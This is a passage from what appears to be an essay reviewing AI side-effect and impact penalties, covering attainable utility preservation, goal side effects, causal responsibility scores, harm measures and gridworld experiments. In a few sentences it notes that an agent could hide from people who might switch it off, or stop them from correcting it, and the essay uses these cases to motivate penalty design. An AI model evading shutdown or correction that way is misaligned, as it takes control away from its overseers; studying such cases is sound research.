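Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this view into a penalty. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward is

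R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal. The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, and λ is the penalty's weight. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal for each state, in which only losses count. Turner and colleagues also count gains, because an agent that expects people to switch it off could otherwise hide from them without a penalty.

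The list of goals can contain duplicates. Suppose the three goals are that the vase is intact, that the owner's wedding present is intact, and that the lamp is intact. Each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it can't. The vase is the wedding present, so the penalty for breaking it is 2/3, while the penalty for breaking the lamp is 1/3. If the designer deletes the duplicate, the penalty for breaking either object is 1/2.

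Suppose the robot earns 10 points on a route where it breaks the vase and 9.5 on a slightly longer one where it breaks the lamp, and λ is 3. With the duplicate, the routes score 8 and 8.5 after the penalty, so the robot breaks the lamp. Deleting the duplicate changes the scores to 8.5 and 8, so the robot breaks the vase instead. The deletion raises the penalty for breaking the lamp, although nothing about the lamp has changed.

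Units also matter, but only if they differ between goals. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer divides the penalty by the penalty for some mild reference action, the result doesn't change when all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same number added to them. Dividing doesn't correct the difference if she scores one goal out of 100 and another out of 1. Under the formula above, the penalty would then be 100/101 for breaking the vase and 1/101 for breaking the lamp.

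A penalty based on goals can count a hundred vases in several ways. Suppose the designer divides by a fixed number instead of by the robot's current total ability. If her only goal is that the house has at least one intact vase, the robot can break ninety-nine without a penalty. If the goal is that all the vases are intact, the first breakage incurs the whole penalty and later ones add nothing. If the goal pays one point per intact vase, every breakage is penalised equally. With the formula above, however, the divisor shrinks as the robot breaks vases, so under this last goal the penalty is 1/100 for the first breakage, 1/99 for the second and 1 for the last. Choosing the goal and the divisor gives the designer more flexibility than relative reachability, which always penalises each breakage half as much as the one before, but she has to decide whether she is protecting the collection or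 each vase in it.

### Goals chosen at random

Turner and colleagues hoped that the designer would not need to choose the goals carefully. In their experiments, they gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about vases or anything else. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with the ability to achieve others. Damage to a factory's expensive equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce many kinds of widget. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if that goal is not on the list.

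But a designer who gives every state its own random reward again relies on the list of states. Suppose a patient agent can move to the best state within reach and stay there. If it can reach n states, the best of their n random rewards is n/(n + 1) on average. In a world that consists of one vase, either intact or broken, breaking the vase reduces the number of reachable states from two to one and the average best reward from 2/3 to 1/2, so the penalty is 1/4 of the agent's total ability. If there are nine other vases, breaking one reduces the number of reachable states from 1,024 to 512. The penalty is then only about 0.001, because the agent can almost certainly find another state that is nearly as good.

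This calculation leaves out discounting, which gives nearby states more weight, so it doesn't predict what happened in Turner and colleagues' small simulations. It does suggest that random goals are likely to miss harms such as breaking one vase in a house full of other things. Breaking the vase affects very few goals, unless somebody has put it on the list, whereas switching the agent off affects almost all of them.

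### What others can still do

An agent's own abilities can be a poor guide to its effects on others. If a robot locks the gardener out of the shed and keeps the key, the robot can still bring about every state it could before. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this objection to both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. A bystander may lose influence over which states come about while other agents can still reach those states, and neither penalty would count the loss.

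Klassen and colleagues avoid this by attaching each goal to the agent who might pursue it. A plan has a "goal side effect" on an agent if the agent could have achieved a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The designer lists pairs of agents and goals, gives each pair a weight, and adds up the weights of the pairs for which the plan has this side effect.

In one example, an oil-leaking truck drives to a factory through a landscape where a beaver and a raccoon live. The beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Animals can't enter a square with oil on it. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places, so with each goal weighted 1, the plan's penalty is 3. But the truck can clean as many as three squares along the way. A plan that includes cleaning leaves the beaver a path to the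 tree and the raccoon a path to the fountain, which reduces the penalty to 1.

Counting changed fluents made the truck's choice depend on how the designer divided the map. Counting goal side effects largely avoids this. If the designer halves the width of the squares and lets the truck clean four times as many to cover the same area, the beaver can reach the tree on the new map whenever it could on the old one.

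The score still depends on how she divides the beaver's goals. She might decide that the beaver just wants building material and list a single goal, to reach either the tree or the wood. The direct route then scores 2, and the plan with cleaning scores 0, because losing the wood no longer matters while the beaver has the tree.

Klassen and colleagues also define a finer measure, which counts "policy side effects". A plan has one if someone can no longer achieve a goal by following a particular policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state. The truck's better plan leaves the raccoon a way to the fountain, but not the way it was going to take. If the designer lists one policy for each of the three goals, this plan scores 2, one for the wood and one for the raccoon's original route. The measure is useful because having to make a new plan is a nuisance even when the goal is still possible.

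Policies are even easier to multiply than goals. If the fountain is five squares east and five squares north of the raccoon, there are 252 shortest routes. If the squares are half as wide, there are 184,756. A designer who lists every route separately will give the fountain a very large weight in the penalty, and that weight will again depend on the size of the map's squares.

This resembles an old problem in political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin doubted that we could measure people's freedom by counting what they are free to do, because possible actions don't come in separate units like apples. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) nevertheless proposes that an AI should increase human power, which it measures by roughly how many goals a person can achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also bases its measures on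 the effective number of attainable goals. In the 2025 proposal, a goal is a set of states. If a designer accepted every non-empty set as a goal, a vase with one intact state and nine arrangements of shards would produce 1,023 goals, and breaking it would make only one of them impossible, the set containing just the intact state.

### Why probabilities help

The duplicate goal raised the penalty for breaking the vase because every entry on the list had the same weight. Equal weights are common. For example, the penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is an unweighted average of the harm an action does according to several value functions.

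Klassen and colleagues suggest that a goal's weight could be the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal. The plan with the lowest score is then the one most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. Suppose the probability that the next agent will want the vase is 0.5, and the designer lists this goal under two names. The weights of the two entries must add up to 0.5, whether they are 0.25 each or 0.4 and 0.1, so breaking the vase always adds 0.5 to the plan's score.

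Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason for using such weights. They consider an assistant that doesn't yet know its real goal but has a probability for each possible one, and a human who will reveal the goal at some later time. They compare it to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and waits where it will be easy to pick up many likely customers. If there is a fixed probability p at each step that the human reveals the goal, the assistant behaves optimally until then by maximising

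R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(baseline) − V_R(s)]

with later rewards discounted by an extra factor of 1 − p. R̄ is the average reward over all the possible goals, V_R(s) is how well the assistant could do at goal R from state s, and E averages over the possible goals according to their probabilities. The baseline term is likewise an average over the states that a fixed comparison policy, such as doing nothing, would have led to by that step.

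This looks much like attainable utility preservation, but its weights come from the problem itself. It also has no absolute value, so when an assistant ruins one goal and makes an equally probable one achievable, the gain can cancel the loss. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own abilities in this way may stop people from correcting it, which is why the 2019 penalty counted gains.

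Probabilities help only if the designer doesn't get them by counting entries. If she lists the vase, the wedding present and the lamp and considers each equally likely, the penalty for breaking the vase is 2/3 again. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects by the tasks an agent may have to do later, and leaves how to choose those tasks' probabilities to further research. According to Turner and colleagues, the paper's approach is approximately a special case of theirs in which every state is equally likely to be the goal. For the vase with nine places and one broken state, the probability that the next task requires an intact vase in some particular place would then be 0.9, the same figure we got from relative reachability.

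A designer could also try to find duplicate goals automatically. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies how to weight the members of a set so that similar ones share some of their weight, with applications such as combining tasks into a benchmark. It doesn't discuss impact penalties, but the idea would carry over to a list of goals. The designer would have to decide how far apart wanting flowers in the vase by noon is from wanting them there by five past, rather than whether they are the same goal. If the vase is the wedding present, then "the vase is intact" and "the wedding present is intact" are at distance zero and share one weight when she measures distance by which states satisfy a goal, but they may be far apart when she measures it by wording.

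Klassen and colleagues also mention a different reason to preserve goals, which is to leave other agents free to choose, even among goals they probably won't choose. The weights would then express how important each goal is. These weights don't have to add up to 1, so the designer doesn't have to reduce the weight of the vase when she lists the wedding present.

### Which goals matter

Lindner and colleagues argue that any deviation measure needs some notion of value. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, most of it toxic, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. The AI chooses the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a lower one lets the AI poison its surroundings. They also argue that if the AI found a way to remove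 carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it ought to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

Attainable utility preservation can distinguish the two kinds of waste if its list of goals includes some that toxic waste would frustrate, such as having clean drinking water. Lindner and colleagues accept this but point out that the designer then has to write value functions that are good enough for every situation, even though she was using an impact penalty because she doubted she could write a good reward function. They consider specifying the values an open problem.

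Turner's partial answer is that the penalty may work even if the correct goal isn't on the list. That is plausible for damage that affects many goals at once, but less so for the drinking water, because a factory robot could still make every kind of widget if the river were poisoned.

Switching from states to goals solves part of the problem. Once the designer has fixed the goals and their weights, she can describe the vase in any amount of detail without affecting the penalty, provided the description shows whether each goal has been achieved. She must still decide what the goals are and how much each one counts. This is an improvement because she can check a claim about what people are likely to want, whereas the number of fluents or shelf positions usually depends on arbitrary choices made in writing the program.

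The designer might, for instance, base the weights on past requests. If 300 of a household's last 1,000 requests needed the vase and 700 needed the lamp, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, however many names people used for the vase. If none of the requests needed the fire escape, its weight would be zero, and the robot could block it with boxes. To prevent this, the designer has to estimate how likely a fire is and how much worse it would be to lose the fire escape than the lamp. She can't get the second estimate from past requests. If the chance of needing the fire escape is one in a thousand, access to it has to be worth 700 times as much as access to the lamp for the two to count equally.

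## Causal models and the agent's share of an outcome

A designer who has decided how bad it is to lose a vase still has to decide whom to penalise when several agents had a part in breaking it. Comparing what happened with what would have happened if a particular agent had done nothing can give absurd results. When two robots hit the vase at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the vase would still have broken if only one of them had hit it, so neither robot is penalised under this comparison.

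Computer scientists who study causation have developed scores for such cases. They represent causes and effects as values of variables, and some think this makes the dispute about events unnecessary.

### Variables and equations

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe a forest fire with three variables. F is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if it doesn't, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation for F is

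F = max(L, M)

If a fire (F) needs both lightning (L) and a match (M), the equation is F = min(L, M). Conditions outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's motives, determine whether L and M are 0 or 1.

An equation works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0, leave the equation for F alone and recalculate F. Researchers call this an intervention. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the equations objective, since in principle we can intervene and see what happens, but they don't think there is a uniquely correct set of variables. Halpern and Judea Pearl had already accepted in *Causes and Explanations* that this choice is partly subjective, and that what counts as a cause can depend on how fine or coarse the model is.

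### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Suppose that lightning strikes and the arsonist drops his match, and that either is enough. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the test in circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. In a given model, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X actually had the value x, and the outcome actually occurred.
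2. We can set some of the other variables to values of our choice so that the outcome depends on X. It must fail to occur when we change X. It must still occur when X keeps its actual value, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. No part of the cause is superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would be a cause of the fire.

To test whether the lightning is a cause, we set M to 0. The forest then burns if lightning strikes and survives if it doesn't, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause.

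The second half of the second condition is there for cases like Suzy and Billy, whose rocks would each have shattered the bottle although hers arrived first. If the model contains only the two throws and the shattering, its equation has the same form as the one for the fire, and both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

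- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

To test Billy's throw, we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters only if Billy throws, as the first half of the condition requires. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we set the variable for whether his rock hits back to its actual value, the bottle survives even though he throws, so his throw fails the test. Suzy's throw passes. Adding two variables to the model has changed whether Billy's throw counts as a cause, although the events are the same.

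The first version of the definition, from 2001, implied that loading a gun that nobody fires can be a cause of a death from someone else's shot. Halpern and Pearl tightened the second condition in 2005 to prevent this. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition by allowing us to hold the other variables only at their actual values. Suzy's throw is still the cause, because we can hold Billy's rock at "doesn't hit". But if either the lightning or the match is enough for a fire, the two together are now the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern considers it an advantage that this version distinguishes a fire that needed both from a fire that needed only one.

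### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock give modellers several rules for choosing variables, and justify these rules mainly by showing how a model that breaks them would mislead us about the effects of interventions.

- To argue that one thing rather than another was the cause, include a variable whose value depends on which it was. A lawyer who claims that A's bullet killed the victim, and not B's, might point to the side of the body that the bullet entered.
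- Give each variable enough values. If a stuck door opens only when someone pushes hard, the variable for the push needs two values. If any push also sets off an alarm, it needs three, for no push, an ordinary push and a hard push.
- Don't use two variables whose values are logically related, such as "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly". No intervention could make the second true and the first false.
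- Make the values of each variable exclude one another. "Whose rock hit the bottle" is a bad variable if its only values are Suzy and Billy, because both rocks might hit, or neither.
- Use separate variables for separate times. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June and burn the forest down, unless it has already burned in May. With a single variable for whether there is a fire, the equations say that he goes camping only if there is no fire, and that there is a fire if he goes camping. They have no solution. A variable for May and another for June solve the problem.

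The last example adapts one of Bennett's. Halpern and Hitchcock find it hard to see how metaphysics could settle whether a fire delayed by rain is the same fire. In their view, though, a modeller can say exactly how the wrong variables will mislead us. They also ask whether a push and a hard push are one event, as Davidson thought, or two, as Kim and Lewis thought, and call such questions "pseudoproblems".

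The rule against logically related values removes some double counting. "The vase broke" and "the vase broke violently" can't both be variables, so adding an adverb can't add an outcome. A modeller also shouldn't give each of the four reports about the vase its own variable, because shards of the vase can't lie on the floor unless it has broken. The wet carpet can have its own variable, since someone could spill water without breaking anything.

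But the rule applies only to variables, and a designer penalises outcomes. In the Halpern-Pearl definition, an outcome can be any combination of values. Suppose the values of one variable are all the ways the vase could end up, from intact to every possible pattern of pieces. "The vase breaks" and "the vase breaks into exactly these pieces" are then two outcomes about the same variable. The model predicts both correctly, and the designer can't use Halpern and Hitchcock's rules to decide which to penalise. They were concerned with prediction, which doesn't require adding outcomes up. She could extend their rule to outcomes and never penalise both of two that are logically related, but she would still have to choose between them.

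Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest testing whether the verdict on a cause stays stable as we add variables to the model. If the verdict settles, we have a strong reason to accept it. If it keeps switching between yes and no, an opponent has good reason to object to any one of the models.

Even the right variables and equations are sometimes not enough to identify causes correctly. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim would survive if either the assassin held back or the bodyguard added the antidote, so the equation for survival has the same form as the one for the fire. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of the victim's survival, which most people would deny.

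Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are and consider only those at least as normal as the actual one. A poisoned coffee is less normal than an unpoisoned one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. They worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since she could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation as normal enough. A developer who chose the ranking could do the same to any claim that their AI agent caused an outcome.

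### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the definition into a score. If X = x is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on X. If X = x is not a cause, the score is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Any one voter's choice would have been decisive if five of the others had voted the other way, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 for the victory. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

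The score changes if we describe the outcome in more detail. Suppose the outcome is that the candidate won by exactly 11 to 0. Any one voter could have prevented this, so k is 0 and each voter scores 1. The voters' scores add up to 11/6 for the victory and 11 for the exact tally, although the same people cast the same votes. The scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

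The choice of variables also affects the score. In the simple model of the rock-throwing, Suzy scores 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive once we suppose that Billy doesn't throw. With the two variables for hits, she scores 1, because we can leave Billy's rock at its actual value, "doesn't hit", and don't have to change anything. Chockler and Halpern think this may be unreasonable, since it means imagining that Billy throws with nothing in his way and still misses, although the story says he never misses. If the modeller rules out such combinations, Suzy scores 1/2 again.

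Allowing a variable to take one more value can matter just as much. Halpern discusses an election that A wins against B by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. But if the model includes a third candidate, C, who receives no votes, they become causes under the two earlier versions of the definition. This is because, if eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would have beaten C by 9 to 8, and a supporter of B could have forced a tie by switching to C. By our calculation, each of B's supporters then has a degree of responsibility of 1/9, slightly less than the 1/8 for each of A's supporters. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the degree of responsibility of B's supporters is 0, because we may not imagine that other people voted differently.

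*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls fewer. If the first can split his votes four and four, the second becomes decisive after one change and scores 1/2. He would still score 1/2 if he had one vote and the first had a thousand. But if the first voter has to cast all his votes together, the second can never be decisive, so he scores 0.

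Degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened, but an agent must estimate its penalty before it acts. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given someone's beliefs before the action. Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely: the bottle has already shattered, both rocks will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility would be 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8.

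The designer has to decide whose beliefs to use when measuring blame. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies as a result, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs but high by the beliefs he ought to have had. A penalty based on an agent's own beliefs would give it a reason not to find out what its actions do, as in Demski's objection to whitelisting.

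### Two robots and one vase

We can apply Chockler and Halpern's definitions to the two robots, although they were not writing about impact penalties. Let R₁ be 1 if the first robot hits the vase and 0 otherwise, and define R₂ the same way for the second robot. Let V be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. Either blow is enough to break the vase, so V = max(R₁, R₂).

The vase would still have broken if only one robot had struck it, so both robots score 0 on the but-for test. Each blow becomes decisive if we remove the other, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

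Suppose instead that the outcome is the vase breaking into exactly these pieces. This outcome required both blows, since either one alone would have produced a different pattern. The equation now has the form min(R₁, R₂), and each robot scores 1 on both measures. The robots' penalties therefore add up to the penalty for two broken vases, although only one broke.

The table also gives each robot's Shapley value. To calculate this share, we introduce the two blows one at a time, in both possible orders, and average what the robot's blow adds.

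| Outcomes on the designer's list | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| It breaks into exactly these pieces | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both | 1 and 1 | 3/2 and 3/2 | 1 and 1 |

These differences affect what the robots do. Suppose each robot earns 10 points on the direct route past the vase and 8 on the detour, and the designer thinks the vase is worth 3 points. If both robots take the direct route, they earn 20 points and destroy the vase, for a total of 17. If both take the detour, the total is 16, so the designer would accept the breakage.

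Suppose each robot expects the other to take the direct route. With a score of 1/2, its own direct route is worth 8.5, so it goes that way, as she would want. With a score of 1, the direct route is worth only 7, so both robots take the detour and give up a total of 4 points to save a vase worth 3. With a score of 0, both take the direct route however much the vase is worth. They would destroy even a vase worth 30 points, which both would avoid with a score of 1/2.

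Describing the pieces exactly can also penalise a robot that did nothing wrong. Suppose a third robot rolls past and shakes the floor slightly, so that the pieces land a little differently. The third robot scores 1 for the exact pieces on both the but-for test and degree of responsibility, the same as the robots that hit the vase. Each of the three robots has a Shapley value of 1/3. Lewis raised the same objection to extremely fragile events.

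The coarser outcome is therefore the better choice here, but the scores still depend on the description. Halpern shows how to change the verdict on a fire by adding variables for how it started, and the same works for the vase. Suppose the designer adds a variable for whether the second robot broke the vase alone, and lets the vase break if either the first robot hits it or this variable is 1. The model still predicts correctly whether the vase breaks, but the first robot's degree of responsibility for the breakage is now 1 and the second robot's is 0, for the same reason that Suzy is a cause and Billy isn't.

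If she also adds variables for whether the first robot broke the vase alone and whether both broke it together, each robot scores 1. The robots' scores have changed from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0, and then to 1 and 1, although the vase breaks in every model. Halpern defends such changes because someone who adds a variable for how the fire started presumably cares how it started. That is reasonable for an investigator, but a robot's designer may add variables only to make the simulation more accurate. Halpern and Hitchcock's own test of stability would give good grounds for challenging the second robot's score in the middle model.

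### Dividing the penalty

According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), economists first used the Shapley value to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together, and researchers have since used it to measure responsibility. To find a participant's share of an outcome, we add the participants one at a time, note how much that participant adds to the total, and average this amount over all possible orders.

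If either blow is enough to break the vase, whichever robot comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. If it takes both blows to break it, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each robot comes first in one of the two orders, so each robot's average is 1/2 in both cases.

Shapley shares always add up to the total that the group produced, so a measure that uses them can't penalise two robots in full for the same outcome. The shares can also differ between cases where the degree of responsibility is the same. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the 100 voters who win by 100 to 99. Chockler and Halpern thought responsibility might be more diffuse in the second election. By our calculation, the Shapley value is 1 in the first election and 1/100 in the second.

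*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives another example in which two measures of responsibility differ. Players 1 and 3 are responsible for an outcome as a pair, and so are players 2 and 3. A score based on the size of the smallest responsible group gives all three players 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The standard Shapley formula gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. But the paper also notes that values of this kind compare players within a single model, whereas degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models. A share also doesn't measure the severity of the outcome, so a robot could have a share of 1/2 in either a chipped cup or a house fire.

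The Shapley value divides the penalty fairly between the robots, but it doesn't determine how many outcomes there are. If the designer lists both the breakage and the exact pieces, the vase is counted twice, so the total is 2 and each robot's share is 1.

Large groups cause a further problem. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) illustrate it in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* with a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects ten others to overfish, so he does too. Each is almost blameless individually, because he could hardly have changed the outcome. Friedenberg and Halpern find this unsatisfactory, since the group is clearly to blame.

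They begin with a measure of individual blame that Halpern developed with Max Kleiman-Weiner. If an agent chose action a when it could have chosen a′, its blame for the outcome relative to a′ is

δ · (N − extra cost of a′)/N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was under a than under a′, and N is a number larger than the cost of any action. The extra cost counts as zero if a′ has a lower cost than a. The agent's blame is the highest value across all alternatives a′. To extend the measure to groups, Friedenberg and Halpern compare what the group did with what it could have brought about by coordinating, and include the cost of coordination. The fishermen as a group have a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but little if no two of them speak the same language. The group's blame is then divided among its members using the Shapley value, which Friedenberg and Halpern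 describe as the only division with several desirable properties. A hundred identical fishermen would each receive a hundredth of the blame.

The allowance for cost makes sense when we judge people, since nobody should have to give up his life to save some fish. In an impact penalty it would count the cost twice, because the agent's reward already includes it. Suppose a lone robot earns 10 points on the direct route, where it breaks the vase, and 8 on the detour, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 2.4. The direct route is then worth 7.6, so the robot takes the detour. If we allow for cost and set N to 10, the detour's extra cost of 2 reduces the robot's blame to 0.8 and the penalty to 1.92. The direct route is then worth 8.08, so the robot breaks the vase.

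### Measures of harm

Some recent work replaces the list of outcomes with a measure of how much worse off someone is. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Although 80% of patients survive under either treatment, doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

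Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off if the agent had taken some default action. If she would have been worse off, the harm is zero:

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* ranges over the possible outcomes of the default action, and U is the person's utility. Treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The benefit is the expected improvement in the remaining cases, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores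 0.7.

This is close to an impact penalty with a default action as the baseline, except that it measures change in utility. If the owner loses 1 point of utility when her vase breaks, the harm is 1 however many variables describe the pieces. The measure also avoids penalising the agent for what would have happened anyway. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI manages Alice's investment and finds a trade that would certainly earn her an extra $10. The trade does no harm by their definition, but an agent averse to variation in her returns would never choose it and might even cancel her investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as its own effects.

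That definition covers a single agent taking a single action. If we apply it to each of the two robots and take doing nothing as the default, each robot's harm is 0 because the owner would have lost her vase anyway. Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated measure for cases where it matters how the outcome came about.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), instead build on Halpern's 2015 definition of cause. By their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

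- Her utility is below a default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The definition is meant to cover the case of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Intuitively, the drone harmed the refugees, although they would have died anyway.

People can disagree about the default level. Suppose a hospital's image-reading system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage of their definition that it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

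They also put everything that makes up the outcome into a single variable, so that nobody can treat one part of an outcome as a cause of another. In the case of the two robots, if the owner considers all broken vases equally worthless, the first robot caused these exact pieces rather than some others, but it did not cause a worse outcome rather than a better one, so the finer description no longer adds a harm. In the simplest model, the two blows together harm the owner and neither does so alone. But if the designer adds all three variables for how the vase broke, each robot harms the owner by itself. Beckers and colleagues have also generalised this definition to a quantitative version that uses probabilities.

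Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate how often harm occurs from how large it is. Their harm rate is the proportion of people who do worse under the chosen action than they would have under a reference action. Their harm value is the average loss, counting people who lose nothing as zero. In their example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

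Harm rate and harm value can rank actions differently. Suppose one cleaning routine chips a cup in 10 of every 100 homes, losing 1 point each time, and another starts a fire in 1 of every 100 homes, losing 100 points. The first routine has a harm rate of 0.1 and a harm value of 0.1, while the second has a harm rate of 0.01 and a harm value of 1. Li and colleagues mainly study an agent that maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate, and with a large enough β, such an agent would prefer the routine that starts fires.

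The harm rate also depends on how the designer divides time, because the agent receives the penalty at every step. If a robot cracks a vase at one step and breaks it at the next, it loses β twice, but if it breaks the vase with one hard blow, it loses β once. TurnTrout's whitelist had the same fault, but the harm value avoids it. If cracking the vase harms the owner by 0.3 and breaking the cracked vase harms the owner by another 0.7, the total is 1 either way, ignoring discounting.

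All of these measures depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different action, which nobody can observe. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 only if its chance of killing someone doesn't depend on whether they would have survived untreated. The harm is 0 if all its victims would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have lived. The survival rates are the same in all three cases, so we couldn't determine which is true from a trial that recorded only those rates.

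Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. In one version of their method, the harm rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (r′ − r)/σ, where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the chosen and reference actions, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average, and outcomes under each action have a standard deviation of 1. Then the harm rate is about 24% if ρ is 0 but only about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Because ρ can't be estimated from the data, Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values.

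## Experiments with simulated agents

If an agent receives its penalty step by step, its designer has to decide whether it should lose reward once, when a vase breaks, or at every step while the vase stays broken. Researchers have learned how this choice affects behaviour mainly by training simulated agents in very small worlds.

### Three baselines in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

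- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The experiments combined each baseline with relative reachability, attainable utility and a simpler deviation measure, unreachability, which depends only on how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Some versions counted only losses, while others counted every difference. Most were tested both with and without discounting.

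The agent learned a table of the reward it expected from each action in each state. It tried random actions less and less often over 9,000 practice episodes, then acted on what it had learned for another 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues also scored performance in each world with a measure hidden from the agent, on which 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 the behaviour they were worried about. For each penalty they tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score. Choosing the weight this way overstates the successes, because a designer who could write down the hidden score would not need a penalty. It also makes the failures more convincing, since a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights worked.

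In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent knock the sushi off, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Nobody can bring the sushi back once it is eaten, so the agent loses reward unless it stops the diner from eating it. Both penalties scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In both inaction baselines the sushi also disappears, and with those the agent left it alone.

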